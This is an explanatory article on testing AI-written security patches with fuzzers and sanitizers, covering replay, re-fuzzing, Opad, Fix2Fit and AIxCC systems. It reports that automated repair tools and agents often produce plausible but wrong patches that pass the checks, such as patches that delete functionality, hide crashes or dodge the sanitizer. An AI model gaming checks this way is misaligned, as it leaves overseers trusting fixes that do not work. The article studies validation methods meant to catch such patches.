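# Fuzzing patched code under sanitizers to test AI-written security fixes

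## How fuzzers and sanitizers test a patched program

A security patch is a source code change intended to remove a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Language models can now write such patches. Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) tried early code-completion models on the task in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*. By August 2025, cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, were writing patches in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven teams' systems worked there for about 143 hours on real open-source projects, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

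The usual way to test a patch is to run the patched program on the original exploit input, which first exposed the vulnerability and is also called a proof of vulnerability (PoV) or proof of concept (PoC). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the common rule that a patch counts as correct if the program no longer crashes on that input and still passes the project's functional tests. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven patching agents more strictly, using many related crashing inputs and comparing the program's behaviour on harmless ones. It found that checking only the original exploit input had inflated the agents' solve rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the automatic checks applied to it, whether or not it is correct. A wrong patch that passes a check is called a false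 accept.

Fuzzing the patched program is one way to catch false accepts.

### Harness, corpus and fuzzer

Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of machine-generated inputs to find one that makes it fail. Much of the code worth fuzzing is in libraries, which have no obvious place to feed in input, so a developer first writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. For libFuzzer, a widely used C and C++ fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, the core of the harness is one function that receives an array of bytes and its length. According to LLVM's manual, *libFuzzer*, this function should tolerate any input (including empty, huge or malformed input), never exit, run fast and behave as deterministically as possible. Determinism matters when testing patches because an intermittent crash is poor evidence about a fix.

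The harness also limits what the test covers, because code that no harness reaches never runs. Large projects have many harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count 301 across the 24 repositories of the AIxCC final, ranging from one for the video decoder dav1d to 55 for the network library ndpi. Five other challenge projects had no harnesses, and the organisers left them out of the scoring. All 24 repositories were in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software.

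A fuzzer like libFuzzer starts from a corpus of sample inputs, ideally a varied mix of valid and invalid ones. It picks a sample, mutates it (changes a byte, inserts one, or splices two samples together) and runs the harness on the result. The compiler adds counters throughout the code so that the fuzzer can record which parts each run reaches. The fuzzer is called "coverage-guided" because when a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input did, it adds that input to the corpus and mutates it further.

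LLVM's manual demonstrates fuzzing on a small function that crashes only when its input begins with the three characters "HI!". Random guessing would take about 16.8 million (256³) tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the characters one at a time, because an input that starts with "H" reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer saves it in the corpus, and one that starts with "HI" reaches another. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer saves its last input at execution 1,832 and triggers the crash directly afterward.

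LibFuzzer also intercepts comparisons. When the code compares a value with a constant, the fuzzer records both operands and uses them to guide later mutations. This helps it pass checks that random bytes would almost never satisfy.

### How sanitizers turn errors into reports

For example, a small C library might read records that each have a 4-byte tag, an unsigned 32-bit length field n, and a payload. The library writes the tag and then n payload bytes, one at a time, into a 64-byte buffer on the heap, and pads with zeros if the input runs out early. It never checks n. Since the tag takes up 4 bytes, the library writes past the end of the buffer whenever n is above 60. The original exploit input has n = 200.

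In an ordinary build, an out-of-bounds write might damage neighbouring data without stopping the program, and the fuzzer would not detect it. A sanitizer is a set of compiler-added checks that stop a program with a report when it makes a certain kind of error. In fuzzing, it serves as the oracle, the rule that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. Unlike static analysis, which examines code without running it, sanitizers need an input that triggers the error, as Pearce and colleagues point out. The fuzzer tries to supply that input.

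AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe in *AddressSanitizer*, detects memory errors. It keeps one byte of "shadow memory" for every 8 bytes of the program's memory. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all 8 bytes, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none of them. Before each load or store, extra instructions shift the address right by three bits, add a fixed offset to find the matching shadow byte, and check it. The sanitizer also replaces the memory allocator with one that surrounds every block with redzones, which are off-limits stretches of memory with negative shadow bytes.

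In the record library, the 64-byte buffer has eight shadow bytes of 0, followed by negative shadow bytes for the redzone. The sixty-first payload byte would land on the first byte of the redzone, so the check fails and the program stops before writing it. The program stops at the same point whether n is 61 or 200.

When memory is freed, the allocator also marks the whole block as off limits and puts it in quarantine, a queue that delays its reuse. The sanitizer detects any access to the block through a stale pointer while the block stays in the queue. It misses an access that skips over a redzone into another live block.

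Besides stopping the program, a sanitizer reports where the error occurred. LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, includes a sample report from a program that reads an array after deleting it. The report lists where the program made the bad read, freed the array and allocated it, each with a line number and a stack trace (the chain of calling functions). It also places the read 4 bytes inside a 400-byte region. The program exits at the first error by design, because later reports could be misleading once memory is corrupted. LLVM puts the typical slowdown at a factor of two and does not expect false alarms.

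UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can detect some errors that don't involve accessing forbidden memory. It adds checks for operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as signed integer overflow, shifts by too many bits or the use of misaligned pointers. According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, by default most failed checks print a message and let the program continue. Unless the tester builds with the option that makes a failed check fatal, the fuzzer may continue past an error in the patched program and leave only a line in a log.

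MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory that the program never set. It reports an error when the program acts on such a value, for instance in an if-statement, and an optional mode traces the value back through intermediate stores to the allocation. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, the tool typically slows a program by a factor of three, and tracing adds another factor of 1.5 to 2. All the program's code, including libraries, must be instrumented; otherwise the tool may report false errors. A patch can easily turn an overflow into this kind of error, for example by skipping the copy for long records but still letting later code use the whole buffer. Those reads stay inside the buffer, so AddressSanitizer does not report them, but MemorySanitizer stops the program at the first decision that depends on an unset byte.

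For this reason, testers build the same harness several times, once with each sanitizer. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an account of one AIxCC finalist, mentions that the SSH server dropbear has 17 harnesses. Building each with three sanitizers produces more than 50 separate programs to fuzz.

Java manages memory itself, so overflows of this kind do not arise in pure Java code. Its vulnerabilities are more often things like a file path that escapes its permitted folder. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java built on libFuzzer, instruments classes as the Java virtual machine loads them, and it can attach hooks to individual methods. Meumertzheim, in *Java Fuzzing with Jazzer [Complete Guide]*, describes a hook that runs whenever the program creates a file object. The hook resolves the real path and throws a distinctive exception if the path lies outside the permitted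 directory. Code Intelligence, the company behind Jazzer, ships ready-made hooks that cover unescaped data in directory (LDAP) queries and the Log4Shell bug, among others. If a dangerous method has no hook, its misuse produces no finding. C and C++ sanitizers usually report a bug by raising an operating-system signal, whereas Jazzer uses a callback, a function that the fuzzer registers in advance, as Team Atlanta's *Jazzer+LibAFL* explains.

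### Replay, re-fuzzing and variant replay

Replay means running a known crashing input on the patched program to see whether it still crashes. The tester applies the patch, rebuilds with the harness and the sanitizer that exposed the bug, runs the input once, and rejects the patch if a report appears. LibFuzzer has a mode for this: given a list of files in place of a directory, it runs each file and does no fuzzing. Sheng and colleagues define a PoV as a triple (h, san, I) of harness, sanitizer and input, and they require of the patched program S′ that

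∀ (h, san, I) ∈ POVs : ¬Trigger(h, san, I, S′)

A patched program passes replay only if no known crashing input still triggers its sanitizer in its harness. Each input must be replayed with its original harness and sanitizer, since the same bytes might produce no report in a build with a different sanitizer. Replay is fast, and a failure is conclusive because the patch has not stopped even the known crash. A pass shows only that these particular bytes no longer cause a report, so similar inputs may still do so.

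Re-fuzzing (or post-patch fuzzing) searches for inputs similar to the original exploit that still trigger the vulnerability. The tester builds the patched program with sanitizers and seeds the corpus with the original exploit input, which should now run cleanly, and some benign inputs, which trigger no sanitizer error and which a correct patch must still handle properly. The fuzzer then runs until it finds a crash or reaches its time limit. If it finds a crash, the tester must determine whether it is a surviving crash, meaning one caused by the vulnerability the patch was meant to remove. A surviving crash shows that the patch is incomplete, and anyone can replay it. A run without crashes is much weaker evidence that the patch works, because the fuzzer tries only some of the possible inputs.

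In variant replay, the tester first fuzzes the unpatched program, starting near the original exploit input, to collect many crashing inputs. LibFuzzer normally stops at its first crash, so the tester runs it in its experimental fork mode with an option to continue after crashes. After discarding inputs that trigger other bugs, the tester replays the rest on the patched program. Shen and colleagues use fuzz-generated crashing inputs in this way. The AIxCC final did something similar with inputs from rival teams. The organisers scored each patch against all teams' valid PoVs, so a patch tailored to one team's input could fail on another's.

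A fixed set of variants tests every candidate patch on the same inputs and gives a repeatable verdict, while two re-fuzzing runs on one patch can disagree. But the variants were all found by searching the old code, so nothing guided that search towards mistakes in the patch itself.

### Five patches for one overflow

Here are five ways to patch the record library. All of them stop the crash at n = 200, so replay accepts all five.

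| Patch | Lengths that still overflow | Replay | Variant replay | Re-fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only n = 200 | every n above 60 except 200 | accepts | rejects | rejects almost at once |
| Reject n above 128 | 61 to 128 | accepts | rejects if a variant falls in the range | rejects quickly |
| Reject n above 60 (correct) | none | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Reject every record | none | accepts | accepts | accepts |
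| Reject when n + 4 exceeds 64 | the four largest 32-bit values | accepts | accepts, barring luck | accepts, barring luck or a boundary value |

Most random changes to the length field expose the patch that rejects only 200. Suppose the fuzzer takes an input with a small n and overwrites the lowest byte of the length field at random. Of the 256 possible values, 194 (about 76%) cause an overflow. For the patch that rejects only lengths above 128, 68 values (27%) do, so the fuzzer still finds a crash after a handful of such mutations. Comparison tracing makes this second patch even easier to break. The patched code compares n with 128, so the fuzzer picks up that constant and can write it into the length field, where it passes the check and overflows the buffer.

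Variant replay does well on these two if the variants are diverse. Of the 195 low-byte changes that crash the unpatched library, 68 lie between 61 and 128, so ten variants drawn independently from that pool would all miss the range only about 1.4% of the time. But if the collection step favoured large lengths, the patch at 128 could pass every variant.

The patch that tests n + 4 accounts for the tag explicitly, but the sum can wrap around because it uses unsigned 32-bit arithmetic. For n = 4,294,967,292 the sum is 0, and for the three values above it the sum is 1, 2 or 3. All four pass the check, and the copying loop then runs into the redzone. A uniformly random length field has a chance of one in 2³⁰, roughly one in a billion, of hitting one of these values, which takes about 30 hours on average at 10,000 executions a second. Comparison tracing does not help, because the constant in the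 comparison is 64, and writing 64 into the length field gives a sum of 68, which the patch correctly rejects. A mutator that often tries extreme values, or a dictionary (a list of byte strings for the fuzzer to insert) with an entry of four FF bytes, may find the crash within seconds.

By default, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer will not flag the addition, because unsigned wrap-around is well defined in C and LLVM keeps the check for it out of the standard group. In an older copy of the OSS-Fuzz build settings, Google turns the check on as an extra coverage signal but suppresses its error messages. Even with messages enabled, the check would fire only if an input made the sum wrap, so reaching one of the four values would still be difficult.

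If the library were changed slightly to refuse records whose payload is shorter than n, an input would have to be about 4 gigabytes long to trigger the overflow. Without a corpus or an explicit length limit, libFuzzer generates no input longer than 4,096 bytes. The patch would still be wrong, but fuzzing with that setting would not reveal the overflow, however long it ran.

That leaves the correct patch and the one that rejects every record. Re-fuzzing cannot distinguish them because its oracle is the sanitizer report, and neither program ever produces one. Rejecting every record is the surest way to pass. The two patches differ only on benign inputs, such as a record with n = 10, which should come through intact but which the second patch rejects. To detect this, a tester needs functional tests or a comparison of outputs, such as the one Shen and colleagues add to their crash checks. The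 fuzzer's coverage count would also drop sharply after such a patch, which is a useful warning sign, but the usual pass-or-fail rule does not include coverage.

### How long to fuzz

Since a longer run tries more inputs, the natural question is how much a given time budget buys. A simple model gives a first answer. Suppose that fuzzing a particular flawed patch turns up crashes at a steady average rate r per minute, independently from one moment to the next. Cut a run of T minutes into m short slices. Each slice produces a crash with probability of about rT/m, so all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − rT/m)^m. As the slices shrink, this approaches

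P(the flawed patch survives T minutes) = exp(−rT)

At one crash per ten minutes, r is 0.1. The flawed patch has a 90% chance of surviving one minute of fuzzing, a 61% chance of surviving five minutes and a 37% chance of surviving ten. The chance falls to 5% after half an hour. At one crash per day, the flawed patch survives a ten-minute run more than 99% of the time.

A fuzzing run without a crash is evidence that a patch is sound, but it is far from proof. Suppose half of all candidate patches are flawed, and each flawed patch crashes at a steady average rate of once every ten minutes. After ten minutes without a crash, the chance that a patch is flawed drops from 50% to 27%. Assuming the same rate for every flawed patch is optimistic. If the fuzzer cannot reach the bugs in half of the flawed patches, 68% of flawed patches survive ten minutes, 57% survive twenty, and at least half survive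 however long the fuzzer runs. The steady rate is also a simplification, because a fuzzer's corpus changes as it runs, and a crash can become easier to reach once the corpus contains the right intermediate input.

A fuzzer can trigger a bug very rarely even when the bug certainly exists. In 2024 Google described a trial cyber reasoning system that its engineers had built for AIxCC's sample challenge, a Linux kernel with a known vulnerability. Even after hours of fuzzing, the fuzzer AFL could not easily find the bug unless the engineers supplied starting inputs close to the solution. Google attributed this to the complicated input format and slow execution. An empty patch to that kernel would very likely have passed an hour of fuzzing without such inputs.

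One precaution is therefore to fuzz the unpatched program first, with the same harness, corpus and time budget but without the exploit input. If the fuzzer fails to rediscover the known bug, finding no crash in the patched program is very weak evidence that the patch works. Rediscovering the bug doesn't show that the fuzzer would expose a flawed patch, because such a patch tends to remove the easy crashes first. In the record library, almost any large n crashes the unpatched program, but only four values still do after the n + 4 patch. The crash rate measured before the patch would therefore be far higher than the rate for the remaining crashes, which is the one that matters. Using more machines also raises the rate, but the cost grows quickly when there are many patches to test.

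### Where a crash after patching comes from

A crash in the patched program may mean that the patch left the original bug in place, that it added a new one, or that the fuzzer found an unrelated bug that was already in the code. Unrelated bugs are not rare in large C projects, so counting every crash as a failure would reject good patches.

The first step is to run the new crashing input on the unpatched build. If that build handles it without a sanitizer report, the patch is suspect, although it may only have opened a path to an old bug that earlier code had blocked. If both builds stop with the same error in the same function, the bug predates the patch and could be either the original vulnerability or another one.

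Crashes are harder to interpret when the same input crashes both builds but produces different reports. Suppose the patch to the record library adds a correct length check, but its error path frees a buffer that the caller will free again. An input with n = 70 then causes an overflow in the unpatched build and a double free in the patched one. The patch caused the second crash, even though the input also crashed the unpatched build. An old, unrelated bug later in the execution path can produce the same pattern, because AddressSanitizer exits at the first error and the overflow would have stopped the program before it reached that bug. Stack traces can distinguish the two causes. In the double free, the trace of the earlier free leads to a line that the patch added.

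Traces are less dependable when the question is whether two crashes share a cause. Sheng and colleagues use the file and line of the crash as a signature and treat PoVs with equal signatures as duplicates, but they note that different signatures can still belong to one vulnerability. For those cases their system shows both crash reports to three language models and goes with the answer of at least two. (A patch also shifts the line numbers below it, so across two builds the names of functions make a safer comparison.)

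A bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows that a sanitizer can report a crash far from its cause. Shen and colleagues attribute the bug to mruby's compiler, which under one condition fails to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The virtual machine later reads an ordinary value as if it were that array, and the sanitizer reports the error there. An agent added a type check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment to a slice of an array still reads out of bounds through another routine. Matching on the crash location would count this as a new bug, even though it has the same cause.

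Version history can help identify the bug behind a crash, regardless of where the crash appears. Google's trial system used bisection, which searches past commits for the first one at which an input crashes the program. If a new crashing input first fails at the commit that introduced the original vulnerability, the old bug has probably survived the patch. If it first fails at the patch, the patch probably caused the crash. Where a trusted reference fix exists, the input can also be run on the program with that fix applied. The crash will disappear if it came from the original bug and persist if it came from an unrelated one. Shen and colleagues audited a reference fix by hand for each of their 213 tasks, but a team dealing with a new vulnerability has no such fix and must rely on traces, bisection and reading the code.

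## Opad and Fix2Fit: rejecting wrong patches by fuzzing before language models

Researchers were fuzzing machine-written patches before language models began writing them. The practice grew out of problems with the repair tools of the early 2010s, which worked by trial and error. GenProg, the pioneer, started from a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It made small edits to the code, tested each edited version and stopped when one passed every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

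Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave correct output even on the tests GenProg had run, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited normally. GenProg had found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Of its 110 patches that gave correct output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some of the deletions introduced new integer and buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 bugs, one more than GenProg.

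Richer tools had the same problem. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two of them, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the same bugs. (The other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes of functionality.) The tools could not have produced a correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and could have produced at most one for 15 of the remaining 24. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one. For PHP the ratio was only tens to one, which Long and Rinard attributed to the size of its test suite, ten times that of any other in the set.

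### Why a crash became the oracle

More tests can catch more wrong patches, and a fuzzer can generate thousands of inputs. But a test normally also needs an expected output, and nobody has specified what an image library should do with a randomly damaged image. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) calls this the oracle problem. Checking for crashes avoids it, because a program should not crash on any input. As the survey *Program Repair* (2022) notes, this lets a tool discard a wrong patch without asking a developer.

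Some earlier systems judged patches by running the patched programs. *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, which patched programs under attack and discarded patches that were ineffective or did damage. *Automatic Error Elimination by Horizontal Code Transfer across Multiple Applications* (Sidiroglou-Douskos, Lahtinen and colleagues, 2015) describes Code Phage, which copied a missing check from one program into another. When an error-finding tool was available, Code Phage reran it on the patched program and then patched any remaining errors.

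In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a filter that could check patches from any trial-and-error repair tool. Their system, Opad, takes the developers' own test inputs, leaves out any that crash the program, and has the fuzzer AFL mutate the rest until two hours pass without a new path through the code. This produced between a few hundred and 31,904 new tests per bug. Opad runs each test on both the unpatched and the patched program and looks for crashes. It also runs the programs under Valgrind, which reports memory errors and leaks, much as the sanitizers in later systems do.

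The verdict rests on a count that Yang and colleagues call the O-measure:

O = number of tests that the unpatched program passes and the patched program fails

Opad rejects the patch if O is above zero. Under Valgrind, a test adds to the count if the patched program shows more memory errors, or leaks more bytes, than the unpatched one. Tests that fail both before and after the patch do not count, since the cause may be an unrelated bug. If Opad had counted those tests, it would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs. The tests would also have done little to distinguish wrong patches from correct ones, since for 92% of the wrong patches, every such test also failed with the correct patch.

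This rule has a serious gap for vulnerabilities, though, because any crash that survives a patch also occurs in the unpatched program. Opad would therefore accept all five patches to the record library, including the one that rejects only n = 200, since every length that still overflows also overflowed before. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) makes the general criticism that Opad can detect only wrong patches that break something new. It also notes that the memory oracle loses most of its effectiveness in Java.

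### What Opad caught

Yang and colleagues tested Opad on patches that GenProg, AE (a GenProg variant), Kali and SPR had produced for 45 bugs in seven systems. Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75.2%).

That figure depends heavily on one bug in the image library libtiff, for which SPR produced 238 wrong patches. Opad rejected all of them. Excluding those patches, it rejected 83 of 189, or 44%. Crashes on fuzzed inputs exposed about 275 wrong patches in total but only about 37 outside that group, while Valgrind exposed 42 using only the developers' existing tests.

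Opad worked best on patches that removed something the program needed. In another libtiff bug, the library called a clean-up routine for some well-formed images as well as for damaged ones. SPR's wrong patches added "&& 0" to the condition, so the routine never ran. AFL's mutated images then left a garbage value in place, and the program crashed when it used that value as an array index. Opad rejected 13 patches with this flaw, and SPR then found the correct one.

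SPR correctly fixed 11 bugs without Opad and 12 when Opad used only crashes on fuzzed inputs to reject patches. When Opad also checked the fuzzed inputs with Valgrind, the total fell to 10 because SPR lost its correct patches for two PHP bugs. In all, Opad rejected three correct patches, each because the patch let execution continue into an older bug. In the libtiff case, the unpatched program exited before reaching an obsolete assertion, while the correctly patched program continued and triggered it.

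A better oracle would have helped in some cases. For 9 of the 45 bugs, Yang and colleagues found generated tests on which the unpatched and correctly patched programs behaved differently without crashing. For the other 36, the fuzzer had apparently not produced inputs that triggered the relevant behaviour, so knowing the right outputs would have added little.

### How Fix2Fit separates candidates

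Opad generates one set of tests per bug and runs it on every patch, so it shares the main weakness of variant replay. *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) introduces Fix2Fit to avoid that weakness. Fix2Fit uses the differences among the patches to steer the fuzzer.

Their main example is a buffer overflow in the video library FFmpeg. A decoder stops if fewer than width + 3 bytes remain in its output buffer, but it needs width + 4, so when exactly width + 3 remain, it writes one byte past the end. Starting from the one crashing input, the repair tool found 1,807 plausible patches. The table compares the faulty check with three of them.

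| Decoder refuses if the space left is | width + 2 left | width + 3 left (original exploit) | width + 4 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| below width + 3 (unpatched) | refuses | crashes | decodes |
| at least width + 3 | crashes | refuses | refuses wrongly |
| below width + 4 (correct) | refuses | refuses | decodes |
| below width + 5 | refuses | refuses | refuses wrongly |

An input that leaves width + 2 bytes exposes the "at least" patch. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer would not keep that input for further mutation, because it reaches no new code.

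Fix2Fit first generates candidate patches that each change a single expression. It can rewrite the right-hand side of an assignment or the condition of an if-statement, or put a new condition around an existing statement. It then keeps the candidates that pass the developers' tests and stop the original crash.

Fix2Fit then groups candidate patches whose expressions have taken the same sequence of values on every input so far. "Below width + 4" and "below width + 5" stay in the same group until some input leaves exactly width + 4 bytes. Testing each candidate separately would be slow, so Fix2Fit replaces the faulty expression with a call to a procedure that evaluates all the candidates in one run.

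The fuzzer is a modified AFLGo, which favours inputs that come close to a chosen place in the code, here the site of the patch. When an input t reaches that site, Fix2Fit counts the groups that t splits, b(t), and divides by the highest count for any input generated so far:

separability(t) = b(t) / max b

Fix2Fit saves any input with a score above zero, even if it adds no coverage, and mutates high-scoring inputs more often. If AFLGo would have made a certain number of mutations of an input with separability s, Fix2Fit multiplies that number by

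M^(s × (1 − 20^(−h/4)))

where M is a maximum that the user sets and h is the number of hours elapsed. (The 4 is the setting that Gao and colleagues used in their experiments.) At the start the factor is 1, so the fuzzer explores as AFLGo would. After one hour the exponent has reached 53% of s, and after four hours 95%, by which time the fuzzer is concentrating on inputs that tell patches apart.

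Gao and colleagues compared rewarding inputs for splitting groups with rewarding them for the number of patches they crash. Rewarding splits eliminated more patches in five of six projects, by one to five percentage points, and tied in the sixth. The neighbours of an input that splits groups are more likely to split groups too, while the neighbours of a crashing input may all be harmless, because a crash often depends on one exact value, as a division by zero does.

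For each input that reaches the patch, Fix2Fit drops every group that crashes on it. Fix2Fit builds the program with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, so their reports count as crashes too. Gao and colleagues also closed the gap in Opad's rule by counting a crash against a patch if the unpatched program passed the same input or crashed on it from the same defect, judging by the stack trace. Under this rule, the patch that rejects only n = 200 fails as soon as the fuzzer tries 201. Fix2Fit also starts fuzzing from the crashing input, which Opad leaves out.

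### What a day of fuzzing eliminated

Most bugs in the existing repair benchmarks were logic errors, so Gao and colleagues assembled 81 defects that OSS-Fuzz had found in six C projects. Of these, 49 were integer or buffer overflows. Each project had between 3 and 23 developer tests, so wrong patches could easily pass. Gao and colleagues fuzzed for 24 hours with Fix2Fit and, for comparison, with AFL and AFLGo. They then checked the patches that survived each run against the inputs from all three fuzzers.

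| Project | Defects | Plausible patches that Fix2Fit eliminated | Fix2Fit survivors with no crash on the pooled inputs | AFL survivors with no crash on the pooled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj.4 | 10 | 71% | 99% | 92% |
| Libarchive | 12 | 28% | 97% | 88% |
| FFmpeg | 26 | 61% | 95% | 84% |
| Openjpeg | 12 | 56% | 91% | 82% |
| Libssh | 8 | 51% | 99% | 83% |
| Libchewing | 13 | 95% | 99% | 94% |

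The elimination rates average 60% across the projects. They are shares of all plausible patches, including correct ones, so they can't be compared directly with Opad's 75%. Steering helped, but not by much. On FFmpeg, plain AFL eliminated 52% and AFLGo 53%.

The last column shows that re-fuzzing can miss bad patches. On average, 85.4% of AFL's survivors had no crash on the pooled inputs, so about one in seven patches that survived a full day of ordinary fuzzing still crashed on an input that another fuzzer found. For Fix2Fit, the rate was about one in 27. The true crash rates can only be higher, because the pooled inputs were also incomplete.

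Fuzzing could not have removed the "below width + 5" patch, because it never crashes. After filtering, an average of 99 groups of patches remained for each FFmpeg defect and 1.3 for each Libchewing defect. Gao and colleagues estimated that knowing the right output for five to ten well-chosen inputs would raise the overall reduction to 93%. They assumed that each right output would rule out all but one of the subgroups that its input separates.

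*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) extended the approach by using fuzzing to search for patches as well as inputs. One fuzzer keeps adding plausible patches to a pool, while another searches for inputs that crash them and removes the patches that fail.

### When candidates became few and elaborate

Opad and Fix2Fit both treated a crash or a memory error as the sign of a wrong patch. Later work kept this assumption, which works no better for longer patches. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in PHP's range function, which handled certain arguments of mixed types in the branch for strings. The developers corrected one condition, so that a call with 9.9 and the string "0" returns ten numbers. An automated repair system instead added eight lines of type checks that raise an error for such a call. Both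 patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, and a sanitizer reports nothing for either.

Language models overturned the assumption that one bug comes with many candidate patches that each take little compute to produce. A day of fuzzing spread over FFmpeg's 1,807 patches comes to about 48 seconds each. A model usually offers one patch or a handful, and each takes far more compute to produce and may change several functions. With only one candidate, there is only one group and no input can split it, so every input scores zero and Fix2Fit's fuzzer has only coverage and distance to the patch to guide it. A handful of candidates helps only a little, because patches that rewrite different functions have no common expression whose values Fix2Fit could compare. Gao and colleagues tested only one-line fixes and expected longer ones to greatly enlarge the search space.

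Language models also changed the consequences of rejecting a correct patch. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* argued that repair tools should reject more wrong patches even at the risk of losing some correct ones, citing evidence that developers do worse with a bad patch than with none. If a tool has a thousand edits to try, a mistaken rejection wastes a few seconds of computing, unless it discards the only correct patch. If a model has to write a new patch, the same mistake requires another round of generation, and each new attempt takes the fuzzing time that 1,807 candidates once shared.

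## ARTIPHISHELL and FuzzingBrain: short fuzzing runs on patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the AIxCC final, each team had to decide in advance how long its system would test a patch, and a patch lost value with every minute of delay. Zhang and colleagues compared the code of the seven finalists and found that only two systems fuzzed patched programs. ARTIPHISHELL, built by the team Shellphish, fuzzed them for five minutes. FuzzingBrain, built by the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, fuzzed them for 25 seconds, and only for patches it had written without an exploit input. The other five relied mainly on replay and, in most cases, the projects' own tests.

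### What a patch could earn

The organisers scored 48 challenges containing 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They had written most of them by hand, modelled on historical bugs, so that language models would not know the fixes from training. (DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 known vulnerabilities, 43 of them patched. The figure of 63 comes from Zhang and colleagues' later analysis.)

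Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a valid exploit input earned up to 2 points and a valid patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points for a patch = 6 × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

To score any points, a patch had to apply cleanly, build, pass the functional tests and stop the crash. In the semifinal, the organisers tested each patch against a single exploit input. In the final, a patch had to stop the crash for one input from every team that had found the vulnerability, as well as for the organisers' own.

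The pool was small, though, with at most seven inputs from the teams, and only the organisers' inputs if no team had found a vulnerability. If the pooled inputs were random variants like those in the record library example, the patch that rejects only lengths above 128 would pass a test of two inputs 42% of the time and a test of eight 3% of the time.

The organisers also gave systems little help in finding out whether the program still crashed after a patch. During the challenge, a system could check whether its patch had built and passed the functional tests, and a patch that failed only those tests did not count against its accuracy. The organisers ran the pooled exploit inputs after the deadline, when systems could no longer submit another patch. A patch that stopped none of the known vulnerabilities counted as inaccurate.

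After the round, reviewers also examined the patches. The guide bans "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that merely hide a problem, such as fixing a double free by deleting every call to free. It also bans patches that dodge the sanitizer, for instance by moving the vulnerable code into a new process. Many of these patches would pass if re-fuzzing were the only test.

The accuracy multiplier scaled a team's total for each challenge according to r, the share of its submissions that were accurate. In the guide, which dates from March 2025, the multiplier is 1 − (1 − r)², so a system that was right half the time would lose 25%. Zhang and colleagues report much milder losses for the final, 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. Those figures fit a fourth power:

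accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system immediately submits a valid exploit input (2 points), a valid patch (6 points) and a "bundle" that links the two. A correct bundle adds half the combined value of the input and patch, or 4 points, for a total of 12. If the patch is wrong, the system gets 2 points for the input, nothing for the patch and −1 for the bundle. Only one of its three submissions is accurate, so the multiplier reduces the 1-point total by 20%, to 0.8.

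If the system had sent no patch, it would have kept its 2 points, so discarding a wrong patch gains 1.2 points and discarding a correct one loses 10. With these scores, a system should submit any patch that has more than about an 11% chance of being right. A stricter test helps mainly when a failure leads the system to write a better patch. If re-fuzzing finds a surviving crash, the model gets a second crashing input to work from, and a successful repair scores about 11 points more than the patch it replaces.

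By the same arithmetic, adding one wrong patch to the three accurate submissions lowers r to 75% and takes about 0.05 points off the total, so a team unsure of its first patch could send a second one. But adding ten wrong patches would take off 35% of the total, or about 4 points.

### ARTIPHISHELL's five minutes

ARTIPHISHELL had two patch writers. One was a group of cooperating language-model agents, including a programmer and a critic. The other gave a model the results of program analysis and asked it for a patch in a single step. The system kept every candidate that passed its checks and ranked them later.

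*PatcherY*, Shellphish's documentation of a patching program first written for ARTIPHISHELL, includes the log of a sample run from June 2024, a year before the final. The model took 17 seconds to write a patch for the Linux kernel's networking code, and compiling the patched code took another 17 seconds. With all the verification steps, the example takes about ten minutes.

The patch in that log shows why further testing might be useful. It rejects an encryption key whose stated length exceeds the size of the message minus two constants. C does this subtraction in unsigned arithmetic, so unless earlier code has ruled out very short messages, the result can wrap around to a very large number, and the check then accepts any length. The n + 4 patch to the record library fails in much the same way. Replaying an input with an oversized key in a message of ordinary size would not reveal the problem,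 but a fuzzer that also shortened messages might.

For the final version of ARTIPHISHELL, Zhang and colleagues list four checks besides the build:

- replay of up to 20 exploit inputs per vulnerability
- the project's own tests
- a language model's judgement of whether the patch is superficial, easy to bypass or harmful elsewhere
- five minutes of fuzzing

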